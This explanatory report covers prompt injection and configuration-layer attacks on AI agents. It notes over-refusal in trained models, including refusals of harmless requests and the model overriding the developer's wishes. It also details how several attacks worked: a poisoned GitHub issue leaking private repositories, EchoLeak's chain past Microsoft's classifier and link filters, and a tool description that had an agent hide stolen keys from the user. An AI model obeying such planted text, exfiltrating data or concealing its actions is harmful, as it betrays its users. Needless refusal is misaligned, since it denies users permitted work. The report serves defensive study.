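# Instruction injection and configuration layers in agentic AI systems

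## What does an agent take instructions from?

An agentic AI system, or agent, is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and act on what they return. Agents write software, handle email and operate web browsers. They take instructions from the person who sets the task, but also from the company that built the product, files in the folder where the agent works, settings, tool descriptions and tool output. Each of these sources is a control surface, meaning that anyone who can write to it may be able to make the agent do something its user did not intend. In the best-known attack, prompt injection, the attacker plants text that the model then follows. Other attacks go through the configuration layer, the files and settings that shape an agent before a task begins, and some of these attacks never involve the model. Most of the public evidence concerns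 coding agents, which routinely read files that other people wrote and can run commands on a developer's machine.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The client, an ordinary program around the model such as a command-line tool, an editor or an app, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The client assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, read a file or search the web. The client executes a tool call, appends the output to the context and sends the longer context back. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer, a message with no tool call.

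Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a small task in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The user asks it to fix some failing tests. The model requests a test run, and the client runs the tests and returns three failures. The model requests two files, then an edit and a second test run, and then replies in plain text that the tests pass. Larger jobs chain dozens of tool calls. Some tools come with the client, while others come from MCP servers, which are outside programs that agents connect to through the Model Context Protocol standard.

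The context grows as the agent works. Bolin explains that each new prompt in Codex contains the whole of the previous one, so text from a file read early on stays in the model's context until the client compacts the conversation, which means replacing it with a summary. Codex also gives each item in the initial prompt a role to mark how much weight it should have. The roles, in decreasing order of priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The user's typed request gets the user role, as does a message of standing instructions that Codex gathers from several sources. The model then receives everything, including the role labels, as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

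Since the model cannot execute anything itself, the client can check each tool call before running it. In Claude Code, permission rules allow some calls and block others, and the mode determines how the client handles the rest. In manual mode, the client asks the user before it edits files or runs most commands. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode in the terminal, a second model reviews most actions instead, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. When a call is blocked, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries something else. The check matters because an agent in a developer's terminal can run any command the developer could.

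### A cloned repository

Suppose a developer clones an unfamiliar repository, copying a project and its history from a hosting site such as GitHub. She starts Claude Code in the new folder and asks it to fix a login bug reported on the project's issue tracker. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* shows a similar bug fix item by item. The table is based on that session, but it adds the issue tracker and the settings files, and the project is one that strangers wrote.

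| What takes effect | Who wrote it | When it takes effect | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Anthropic | At the start | Nothing |
| Environment details: folder, platform, git status, recent commits | The client collects them; contributors wrote the commits | At the start | Nothing |
| Memory notes | The model, in earlier sessions | At the start | Nothing |
| Personal instruction file | The developer | At the start | Nothing |
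| Project instruction file | The repository's authors | At the start | Nothing |
| Tool names, then full tool descriptions | Anthropic or the MCP server's authors | Names at the start, descriptions when a task needs them | Nothing for the names |
| One-line skill descriptions, then full skills (reusable packages of instructions) | The developer, the repository's authors or a third party | Descriptions at the start, a full skill on use | Nothing for the descriptions |
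| The request | The developer | When she types it | All of it |
| The bug report | Whoever filed it | When the agent fetches it | That a tool ran |
| Source files and tests | The repository's authors | When the agent reads them | A line with the file's name |
| Rules tied to certain folders or file types | The repository's authors | When the agent reads a matching file | A one-line notice |
| Test output | The repository's code produces it | After the client runs the tests | A short summary |
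| The model's explanations and edits | The model | As it works | All of it |
| Personal settings | The developer, or the client on her behalf | At the start | Her own file, if she opens it |
| Employer's managed settings, if any | Her organisation | At the start | The source, if she checks the status screen |
| Project rules that forbid an action or demand a prompt | The repository's authors | At once | A prompt or refusal when a rule applies |
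| Project rules that allow actions; most environment variables | The repository's authors | After she trusts the folder | The trust dialog |
| Project hooks (commands the client runs at set events) | The repository's authors | At the event, such as a file edit | Nothing when they run |
| Project MCP servers | The repository's authors declare them | After approval | An approval prompt, which some sessions skip |

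In Anthropic's walkthrough, which uses illustrative token counts, about 7,850 tokens enter the context before the developer types anything, and her request adds 45. By the time the bug is fixed, the context has grown to roughly 19,700 tokens. Some 11,200 of those come from the project's instruction file, its rules, its source files, searches through them and the output of its tests. Colleagues write that material in an ordinary working session, but here strangers wrote it, and the terminal showed the developer little more than file names.

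The items also load at different times, which matters later in a long session. When the client compacts the conversation, it reloads the project's main instruction file from disk in full, but keeps only what the summary includes of the bug report. In Claude Code, this file is named CLAUDE.md, but Anthropic's *Context window* notes that AGENTS.md, a file name that several agents share, can load in its place. Claude Code can therefore take instructions from a repository written for another agent.

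Anthropic ranks a project's committed settings file above a developer's own settings file for all projects, so the repository's value applies for most keys. The developer can override it with a local file for that project, and an employer's managed settings override all of these files. The client ignores some keys when they come from a repository, so a committed file cannot, for example, start the agent in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

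### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator and user did not authorise. The injection is direct if someone types it into the prompt, and indirect if it arrives in content the agent reads while working. Direct injection is of little concern in the example because the developer has no wish to attack her own machine. It is a greater worry for a company whose customers type into its chatbot. The developer's risk comes from the bug report, the source files and other material that enters the context without her putting it there. The distinction blurs slightly if she pastes the stranger's bug report into her request, because the text then arrives by the direct channel although somebody else wrote it.

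The idea of prompt injection dates from May 2022, when Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection" and a Twitter user wondered whether a "prompt-injection attack" could do to language models what SQL injection does to databases. The programmer Simon Willison arrived at the term independently and made it popular that September. The early attacks were direct. A program would ask a model to translate whatever the user typed, the user would type an order to ignore the translation task, and the model would obey. In 2023, *Not what you've signed up for*, by Kai Greshake and colleagues, described the indirect form, in which the order sits in outside content and the user never sees it. The paper reported successful attacks on several systems, including GPT-4.

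*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) sorts indirect injections against coding agents by where the attacker leaves the text. It may be in or around the repository, in an instruction file, a code comment, an issue or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). It may also be in documentation, including the manifest that lists a project's packages, or on web pages that the agent finds by searching. The paper puts poisoned tool descriptions in a separate class of attacks on protocols, but they are also indirect injections by the definition above, because a tool description is text that the model reads and the user did not write.

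### Persuading the model and configuring the client

Suppose the person who filed the bug report is hostile. Below a plausible account of the login fault, he adds a paragraph telling whatever agent picks up the job to look up the credentials stored on the machine and include them in its reply, as if this were part of the diagnosis. The agent fetches the report, and the client appends it to the context. If the model takes the paragraph as part of its task, it writes a tool call to read the credentials, and the client executes the call if the permissions allow. Another call posts the result where the attacker can read it. Maloyan and Namiot describe a similar attack through GitHub's MCP server, in which the injected text made access to private files sound necessary for the fix. The attack depends on the model writing these calls, so it fails if the model reads the paragraph and simply continues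 working on the login bug.

A hostile repository author can also use hooks, which are commands in the settings that the client runs automatically. In Anthropic's walkthrough, a hook runs Prettier, a code formatter, after every file edit. The model does not request this and cannot decline it, and the terminal shows nothing when it happens. In the documentation's words, "hooks run as code, not context". If the repository's author names a different program in the hook, the client will run that program after the first edit, however well the model behaves.

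An outsider can steer an agent either through text that the model reads and acts on, or through a setting that the client applies. The two routes call for different evidence and different defences. Whether the text works depends on the model, the wording and, to some degree, chance, so researchers measure its success rate over many attempts, and better training can lower that rate. A setting takes effect whenever the client's rules allow it, so a more discerning model doesn't help. The client's design can help, as can the person who decides whether to trust the folder.

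A developer deciding whether to trust a repository may have little information. Adversa AI, a security vendor, built a demonstration repository in which two small configuration files declare a tool server and approve it in advance. Once the developer accepted the trust dialog, the client started the server as a program with the developer's full privileges. The vendor complained that a recent version of the dialog no longer mentioned such servers. Anthropic's current security documentation describes a separate approval prompt for servers that a project declares, but notes that some sessions skip it. The demonstration therefore shows the mechanism but may not match what a developer would see today.

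The routes can also overlap. The client starts an MCP server, but the server's tool descriptions and results then reach the model as text. A rule that pre-approves a command does nothing by itself, but it removes the check that might have stopped a misled model. An instruction file belongs to the first route, although it can look like a setting because the client loads it automatically. The file is only text and has no effect until the model acts.

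### The components of the configuration layer

A project can contain many of these files. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Red Hat, examined them across public GitHub repositories. It calls the configuration layer the "harness", a word that Anthropic and OpenAI use for the client itself. The following list of components adds permissions and environment variables to the study's list.

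- Instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, give the model standing guidance for a project.
- Skills hold written instructions for one kind of task, and some bundle scripts for the agent to run.
- Commands are prepared workflows that the user triggers by name.
- Subagent definitions describe helper agents. A helper usually works in a context of its own and hands back only its final text.
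- Hooks are commands that the client runs automatically at set events, such as the start of a session or an edit to a file.
- MCP server declarations tell the client which outside tool programs to start or connect to.
- Permission rules fix which tool calls the client runs without asking, which it asks about and which it refuses.
- Environment variables are named values that the client and the programs it starts look up as they run, for instance to choose a model.

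Kapner and colleagues collected 2,660 assembled setups and 511 collections of skills. The median setup had six components and about 7,000 tokens of text, of which 1,198 load in every session. About three quarters of the setups contained skills, two fifths declared MCP servers, and a fifth had hooks or settings files. A scanner estimated the token figures from the files, and the study did not measure what any client loaded. The median setup does not represent a typical repository, because the search favoured projects that advertise their agent tooling and the study dropped more than 1,600 candidates that had only instruction files. Still, about 1,200 tokens is many times the length of most requests. Some of these files also affect security, since 15.4% of the setups left the version of a tool server's package open or approved broad execution rights in advance.

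### What the attacker can write

Whether an attack is possible depends on what the attacker controls. Maloyan and Namiot rank attackers by capability. The least capable can file issues, propose code changes and publish web pages or documentation, but cannot access private repositories. Attackers at the next level can also publish MCP servers, skills or extensions, perhaps on an official marketplace, and the most capable can also interfere with network traffic. None of them can directly alter the system prompt, intercept communication between the user and the agent, or access the user's machine beyond what the agent exposes.

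In the example, the routes open to an attacker depend on what he can write. Filing an issue on a public project usually requires only an account, but it only lets him put text before the model. The same is true of owning a web page that the agent happens to read. A package's author can plant text in the documentation and error messages of a package the project uses, and the package's code runs whenever the tests call it, as it would for a developer working without an agent. The repository's author controls the most. He supplied the source files and the instruction file, and also the hooks, permission rules and server declarations, so both routes are open to him once the developer trusts the folder.

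The assumption about the system prompt needs a small qualification here. According to Anthropic, Claude Code adds recent commits to the end of its system prompt, and these are written by the project's contributors. The attacker cannot edit Anthropic's instructions, but a few lines of his own may appear below them.

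## Why do models follow instructions that nobody authorised?

The malicious bug report in the earlier example succeeds only if the model treats a stranger's paragraph as part of its task. Most programs avoid this mistake by keeping their instructions separate from the data they process. A language model receives both in one sequence of text. It can learn to give some passages more weight than others, but no internal mechanism prevents it from acting on any of them.

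### One sequence of tokens

The client sends the model's provider a structured request that keeps the system prompt, the user's message and each tool result separate. According to *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's interfaces give tool output its own type of message or item, while Anthropic's puts it in a labelled block inside a user message. Software then joins the parts of the request into one sequence, in which special tokens, or role markers, show where each message begins and which role it has.

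For the login bug, the sequence might open with a system marker and Anthropic's instructions, followed by a user marker, the project's instruction file and the developer's request. The model's call to fetch the bug report would come next, then a marker for the tool result and the report itself, which includes the hostile paragraph. The model computes each new token from everything before it. The markers influence the result because the model learned in training what usually follows them, but they do not restrict how the text after them can affect the output.

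Role markers began as a formatting trick. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, recall that an early model given a simple sum might reply with another sum, because it was only continuing the text. Users worked around this by typing labels such as "User" and "Assistant" into their prompts, and developers later replaced the labels with formal markers that software inserts. An outsider therefore cannot normally place a real marker in a bug report, but can still write text that resembles a marker or sounds like a user. Whether this works depends only on the model's training.

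### The comparison with SQL injection

Programs query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a website lets visitors look up an order by surname, and its program pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL query. A visitor can type a surname followed by characters that end the name and begin a new command. The database reads the whole string as SQL, so it runs the visitor's command too.

A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder for the surname, and supplies the surname separately. The database fixes the query's structure before applying the value, so it can only compare the value with the surnames it holds. Nothing the visitor types can become a command, and nobody has to recognise the input as an attack.

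In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, the centre's technical director David C argued that language models have no equivalent of the repair for SQL injection, so prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the same way. In one of his examples, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in his CV to approve him. The model cannot handle the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's text separately, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Researchers can try to detect injections, mark which text is data or train models to favour the real instructions, but in his view all of these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

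An agent also needs to use its data differently from a database. A database only checks whether the surname in the query matches a record, but the bug report should influence what the agent does next, including which files it opens and which tests it runs. The report would be useless if a placeholder prevented it from affecting the agent's actions.

David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary one. If they cannot fix a model, they have to use the software around it to limit what it can do when someone misleads it. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection attacks, which peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

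The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common software risks, returned to the problem in June 2026. Its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in OWASP's list of risks for agentic applications, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. The new edition catalogues recorded vulnerabilities, vendors' advisories and reports of breaches, whereas the previous year's catalogued plausible threats. Help Net Security gives the same root cause as David C and adds that hostile text can carry the same authority as an operator's instruction. This can happen, but current models tend to give tool output less weight.

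The lack of a hard boundary between instructions and data does not prove that models must be easy to mislead. People also read both in the same language, with no parser to separate them, yet strangers rarely hijack them. An accountant who receives an email ordering her to pay a new supplier does not obey just because it is an order. Ye and colleagues note that people take the source into account, so a transfer request that would be routine from a manager alarms them when it comes from a stranger.

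Fraudsters do deceive accountants, but the comparison has limits. An accountant can telephone the manager or look at who is standing at her desk, while a model must work out the source from the sequence itself unless the client gives it another way to check. An attacker can also try hundreds of wordings on a copy of the same model before filing the bug report. David C's claim is about complete mitigation, so the objection does not refute it, but how rare training can make the failures remains an open question.

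### Training a model to rank its sources

If people can learn to weigh a request by its source, models may be able to as well. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to teach models this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They ranked the system message first, the user's message second and tool output last.

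"The Instruction Hierarchy" calls an instruction from a lower-priority source aligned if it fits the higher-priority instructions and misaligned if it does not. The model should follow aligned instructions and disregard or refuse misaligned ones. If the system message sets up a car sales assistant, a user's request to speak Spanish is aligned and an order to sell a car for a dollar is misaligned. A question about fluid dynamics also counts as misaligned because it has nothing to do with selling cars, even though it contradicts nothing in the system message.

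To build aligned examples, Wallace and colleagues took a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into smaller instructions and placed these at different levels. They trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the highest level. For misaligned examples, they generally trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed. For web browsing, they trained a second model to write injections into search results, rewarding it when it confused the target model. They then trained the target model to answer as it would have with the clean results.

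Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples. The trained model resisted attacks better on all their main tests, by up to 63%. It also resisted jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) better, although they had deliberately left these out of the training data. Simply stating the ranking in the system message worked far less well. However, the trained model more often ignored or refused harmless requests that resembled attacks. They also made a simplification that matters for agents, treating every instruction that appears during browsing or tool use as misaligned.

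*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a successor from OpenAI, adds a developer level between system and user and defines the ranking as a procedure. The procedure starts with B, the set of all possible responses, and works down from the highest role. At each role, C is the set of responses that the role's instructions allow. If B and C overlap, B becomes B ∩ C. If they don't, B stays the same and the model ignores that role's instructions. Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the user asks for an answer in Spanish, and a web page contains an instruction to reveal the PIN. After the system and user instructions are applied, B contains only Spanish responses that keep the PIN secret. None of these follows the web page's instruction, so the model ignores it.

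Taken literally, this procedure would keep the hostile bug report's request for credentials unless a higher-priority message ruled it out. The developer's request does not mention credentials, so some responses satisfy both. Wallace and colleagues' definition excludes the bug report's request because it treats any instruction unrelated to the task as misaligned.

Guo and colleagues also changed how the conflicts are created. Each training task contains a high-priority instruction, a blank for a lower-priority message and a short Python program that grades the response. The high-priority instruction is easy to follow on its own. For example, it may require the model to include a certain word, write only in a certain format or keep a PIN secret. An attacker model without safety guardrails fills the blank. It drafts a message, tests it on the model in training, receives the grade and revises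 the message until it stops or uses up its budget. The model in training then responds several times to the final message and is rewarded when the program determines that it followed the high-priority instruction. As the model improves, the attacker has to find harder conflicts.

The program does not need another model to judge whether an instruction took precedence, which makes the reward harder to cheat. But a model could still score well by refusing whenever it sees a password, so Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. When they trained without these requests, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

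With the full set of tasks, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, while the quality of its chat answers fell slightly. Most of these tests involve conflicts between the people who configure a model and the people who use it. Human attackers who could keep revising their messages still succeeded on 11.7% of the tasks, down from 36.2%.

Other researchers have varied the training method. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds each example from two conflicting text-processing instructions. Python programs carry out both instructions to produce the preferred and rejected responses, so no model has to write them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels, up from three or four in earlier published methods,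 and gives more serious violations more weight in training.

### StruQ and SecAlign

Two other methods, StruQ and SecAlign, use a simpler division, with one channel for instructions and another for data. StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the closest of the training methods to a parameterised query. A program puts the developer's instruction and the outside text into separate parts of the prompt, with reserved markers between them, and removes any imitation of those markers from the outside text. The model then trains on examples with stray instructions in the data part and learns to follow only the developer's instruction. Wallace and colleagues note that StruQ teaches a model to ignore every instruction in the data, while their own method, a hierarchy, lets it follow those that fit with higher-priority instructions.

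SecAlign (2025) uses preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same input. Each input contains an injection, and one response follows the developer's instruction while the other obeys the injection. Training makes the first response more likely and the second less likely.

Neither method provides the guarantee that a database does. The program can keep real markers out of outside text, but it cannot make the model heed the markers, because both channels still end up in the same sequence. The strict rule suits a narrow task such as summarising or translating a document, where the text should never change the job. It suits an agent less well, because an agent often learns how to do its job from what it reads.

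### How models judge where text came from

A model may resist an injection because it detects that the text came from a tool, or only because the text resembles a familiar kind of attack. Ye and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by measuring the model's internal activations. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five different roles, then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the role from the activations. Since the passages were identical across roles, the probe could only learn the effect of the markers.

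Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening. On average, it gave the model's private reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when there were no markers, and 85% when the whole conversation was marked as user text. The style of the text seemed to matter more than its label. Across four models, text written in the style of a user but given a tool marker scored between 76% and 88% as user text, and never more than 20% as tool output.

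The same measure predicted whether attacks would succeed. Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages. They kept the command fixed but varied the wording around it with 212 templates, some of which stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group the probe scored as least like user text, and 70% in the group it scored as most like user text. In another experiment, they added fake reasoning to the model's input to justify a harmful request. Rephrasing that reasoning to remove the model's usual style, while keeping the argument, cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

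These results suggest that models often infer who is speaking from how the text sounds. They don't fully establish the cause, since a change in wording can also make a command more persuasive in other ways. The probes covered four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may represent roles differently. Ye and colleagues also found that the further text is from the start of the sequence, the less it looks like a system message to the model, whether or not they inserted system markers. This may help explain why long system prompts lose some of their effect.

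Newer agents resist many known attacks. He and colleagues hid three published kinds of injection in a project's README file and tested six coding agents, with 13 attacker goals and up to ten attempts per method. When the agents could run commands without further review, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi carried out none of the goals. Qwen Code and OpenCode each carried out one goal, with only one method, while Gemini CLI carried out between three and seven, depending on the method. The fake reasoning that Ye and colleagues used worked only on Gemini CLI. These results are an improvement, but they do not show that the models have learned to track sources. The attacks were already public and the malicious script was in plain view, so a model could refuse because it recognised the trick or the harm.

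Ye and colleagues argue that this kind of resistance can also block legitimate commands. A model that cannot tell a user's command from a web page's must treat all similar commands with caution, including the user's. If it learns to resist requests to upload files, it may refuse when the developer wants a file uploaded, so the model makes the decision instead of the developer.

### Instructions the model should follow

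Agents also have to follow some of the instructions they find. Suppose the developer asks Claude Code to get the cloned project running. The agent opens the build guide, which lists packages to install and commands to run. The guide arrives as a tool result, at the bottom of the ranking, but the developer wants the agent to follow it. A model that ignored every instruction in tool output, as Wallace and colleagues' first version did, could not do this task, and they listed this rule among the things to refine.

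The developer's request gives the guide some authority but doesn't define its limits. That authority clearly covers installing the listed packages but not uploading her credentials. A step that downloads a script from another site and runs it is harder to judge, because genuine guides sometimes include one and an attacker could write the same line. The guide has the same rank in all three cases, so the model has to consider the step itself and what the developer would want.

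Instruction files pose a harder problem because the client gives them a high rank from the start. He et al. examined captured requests, session histories and source code to see where coding agents place these files. Codex loads AGENTS.md at the same level as the user's messages, and Claude Code does the same with CLAUDE.md. Kimi and OpenCode load AGENTS.md at system level, where it can constrain the user's request but not necessarily override the client's core system prompt. When the agent opens an ordinary file with a tool, the contents arrive as tool output. The same sentence therefore ranks low in a README, higher in AGENTS.md under Codex, and higher still in AGENTS.md under Kimi.

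This arrangement makes sense if the developer or her colleagues wrote the file, since they want the agent to use their test commands and coding conventions without being told each time. But in the cloned repository, a stranger wrote it. Training the model to respect the ranking does not help and may do harm, because the stranger's text now ranks at least as high as the developer's request. The model may still refuse an instruction to steal credentials, whatever its rank. But such files typically contain instructions like running a setup script before the tests, and that script could do anything.

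Adding more levels to the ranking would not solve this by itself. To rank the file correctly, the client would need information about who wrote it and how much the developer trusts that person, and the file's name does not provide that information.

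## How can a tool's results or description redirect an agent?

Tool results rank lowest in the instruction hierarchies that developers train into their models, but an agent gets most of its information about a task from them, and they often contain text written by strangers. A tool's description is a less obvious route for an attacker. Whoever wrote the tool supplies the description, and the model reads it before deciding whether to use the tool.

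### From planted text to an outside effect

The attacker can use the hostile bug report to steal the developer's credentials only if every step described in the first section happens: the agent retrieves the report, the model treats it as part of the task, the client runs a tool call with her access, and the data reaches the attacker. The agent will almost certainly retrieve the report, because she asked it to work on that bug. By contrast, an attacker who plants text in an email or a web page has to guess what the user will ask about.

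The attack fails if any of these steps fails. Retrieval depends on the user's question and how the tool searches, while the misreading depends on the model. The permissions granted by the user or her employer determine what the agent can reach, and the client and the services it can contact determine whether the agent can send data out. A model that misreads the report cannot leak anything if it can reach nothing of value or has no way to send it out.

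### The confused deputy

The person who filed the bug report isn't allowed to read the developer's credentials, but the agent is, because it works under her account. The operating system therefore lets the agent open the file and can't detect that the instruction came from the bug report. Passwords and file permissions don't stop the attack because the attacker doesn't have to break them. The agent is the confused deputy that David C warned about, a program that misuses authority it legitimately holds.

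An attacker can also redirect an agent by exploiting an ordinary program that gives it tasks. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that the firm Manifold Security had found such a weakness in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension waits for a click before it runs any of nine built-in tasks, but it does not check that a person made the click. Another extension can forge the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This happens silently if the user has set Claude to act without asking. The attacker doesn't have to plant any text for the model to misread, because Claude for Chrome gives the model the task.

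### A public issue and private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack through a tool result from beginning to end. The security company connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, to a demonstration GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The account held one public repository and several private ones. The researchers filed an issue on the public repository, as any outsider could have done, and put an injection in it.

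The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the game's open issues. The model read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and wrote what it found into a pull request on the public project. The pull request disclosed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and their salary.

According to Willison's note on *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the injection praised the project and regretted that its author was not better known. To fix this, it asked the agent to read the README files of all the author's repositories and add a chapter based on them. This did not look much like an attack, because issues often ask for better documentation and an agent looking through open issues would normally find requests for work. The request made the theft possible because "all" included the private repositories.

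Two permissions made the harm possible. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the server works on the user's account, which gives the agent access to private information. The agent could also open pull requests in a public repository. With access to only that repository, it would have had nothing secret to publish, and without permission to open pull requests, it would have needed another way to send the data out. Willison calls the combination of private data, hostile instructions and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta".

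The user could also have intervened, since Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default. A user who read every prompt could have noticed the agent asking to open a private repository while working on a public one. Invariant Labs reports that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. This seems plausible, but the company gives no figures, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* presents it as the researchers' suspicion.

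Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server, because the server had done what the agent requested and the agent had the right to request it. The company recommended giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also published a rule that software between the agent and the server can enforce, which blocks any call that names a different repository or owner from earlier calls. Under this rule, an agent that has read the Pac-Man issues cannot open a private repository in the same session.

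The rule's main strength is that it doesn't depend on recognising the injection. But it also blocks legitimate work across several repositories, and it would not stop the issue from making the agent damage the public project itself. Invariant Labs sells the product that enforces the rule, so it had an interest in finding that the model's training was not enough. Its demonstration shows that a highly trained model could fall for a simple injection, but the report gives no success rate, and newer models may behave differently.

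### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and placing what seems relevant in the model's context. Outsiders cannot use Copilot, but they can email people who do. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, a security research group, used a single email to extract data from Copilot. The victim only had to ask Copilot about a topic the email covered, without opening the email or clicking anything. The public vulnerability catalogue lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711.

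The attacker first had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. Search systems like Copilot's often convert each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetch the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. A short email has one vector, which will be close to those of only a few questions. Ravia therefore wrote a long email that the system would probably split into pieces, each with its own vector. Each section had a heading on a subject that employees ask about, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions. Aim Labs did not know how Copilot's search worked internally, but Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

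Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and the attack got past each of them.

- A classifier screened incoming content for injections. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Ordinary business email is full of such instructions, so the classifier let it through.
- Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers. The instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information in its context into a web address on the attacker's server, and to write the link in a less common format that the filter did not recognise.
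- A link still required a click, so Ravia had the model produce an image instead. A browser fetches images automatically, and the request for this one carried the stolen data in its address.
- The browser would load images only from a list of approved domains. One of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address it received, so the browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker.
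- Copilot normally names the sources it has used. The email asked its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons.

Ravia compares the email to an unprivileged program that gets a privileged one to open protected files on its behalf. The attack relied on Copilot's permission to read whatever the employee could read and to place it in the same context as mail from outside. The stolen data could include the chat history and any document Copilot had fetched. The Teams service was also a confused deputy, in the more conventional sense. The browser trusted it as part of Microsoft, and the service forwarded requests to an address that the browser would have refused to contact directly.

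In EchoLeak, the model only wrote an answer, and the client sent the data out by displaying it. Unlike the GitHub attack, this did not require the model to call a tool that sends data, so asking for approval before every tool call would not have prevented the leak. An agent's designers therefore also have to secure how the client renders text.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finalised a patch in May. Information Security Buzz noted that Microsoft applied the patch on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Public disclosure followed in June. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study by Reddy and Gujral, records no exploitation in the wild, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

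Ravia does not explain what Microsoft changed. Either recognising the other link format or restricting the Teams service would have broken this chain, but neither would stop an outsider's email from entering the same context as internal documents. Willison (2025), in his note on *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Kayssel's *MCP Security* describes a later Copilot leak, also patched, that sent data out through web fonts instead of images.

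Microsoft has since added a defence at an earlier stage, when email is filtered. *MC1422060* (2026), a notice to administrators, announced that Defender for Office 365 would detect emails containing injections aimed at AI assistants and quarantine those it was confident about. Customers on the more expensive plans have had this by default since early July 2026. It may catch a good deal of hostile mail, but it must also detect injections that look like messages to a colleague, as the one that got past the classifier in 2025 did.

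### Tool poisoning

In both cases the tools were legitimate and the hostile text came from somebody else. An attacker who runs an MCP server can instead put hostile text in a tool's description. When a client connects, the server returns a list of tools with a name, description and parameters for each, and the client passes these to the model. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) breaks the attack into twelve steps. The hostile text arrives in the third and fourth, when the client requests and receives the tool list, before the user has made any request. In the fifth, the client stores the descriptions without checking them.

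Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this attack "tool poisoning". The company built a server with a tool that adds two numbers but also takes a third parameter, a side note that the addition does not need. The tool's description states that the tool will fail unless the model first reads two files and passes their contents as the side note. One file holds credentials for other MCP servers, and the other is the user's private key for logging in to remote machines. The description also instructs the model to talk about the mathematics of addition while it does this, and not to mention the files in case this upsets the user.

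Invariant Labs tried the tool in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent read the files and sent them to the attacker's server in the arguments of the tool call, so the attacker didn't need a public comment or disguised image to get the data out. The user had asked the agent to add numbers and expected it to call the addition tool. Cursor asked for approval, but its dialog hid the full arguments even in the extended view, so the user could approve the call without seeing the key in it.

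Models learn how to use a tool from its description, so they have good reason to follow it. A legitimate description may include an instruction to look up a customer number first and pass it as a parameter. The poisoned description has the same form, and only the choice of files shows that it is malicious. As with the build guide in the previous section, the model cannot ignore the instructions and still do its job.

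Poisoning matters most when the server runs on the attacker's computer. Such a server normally receives only what the client sends it, so the attacker needs the agent to fetch the key. The client can also start a server as a program on the user's machine, and a project file can configure it to do so. That server may be able to read the key directly, so its author has little need to persuade a model unless the program's access is restricted and the agent's is not.

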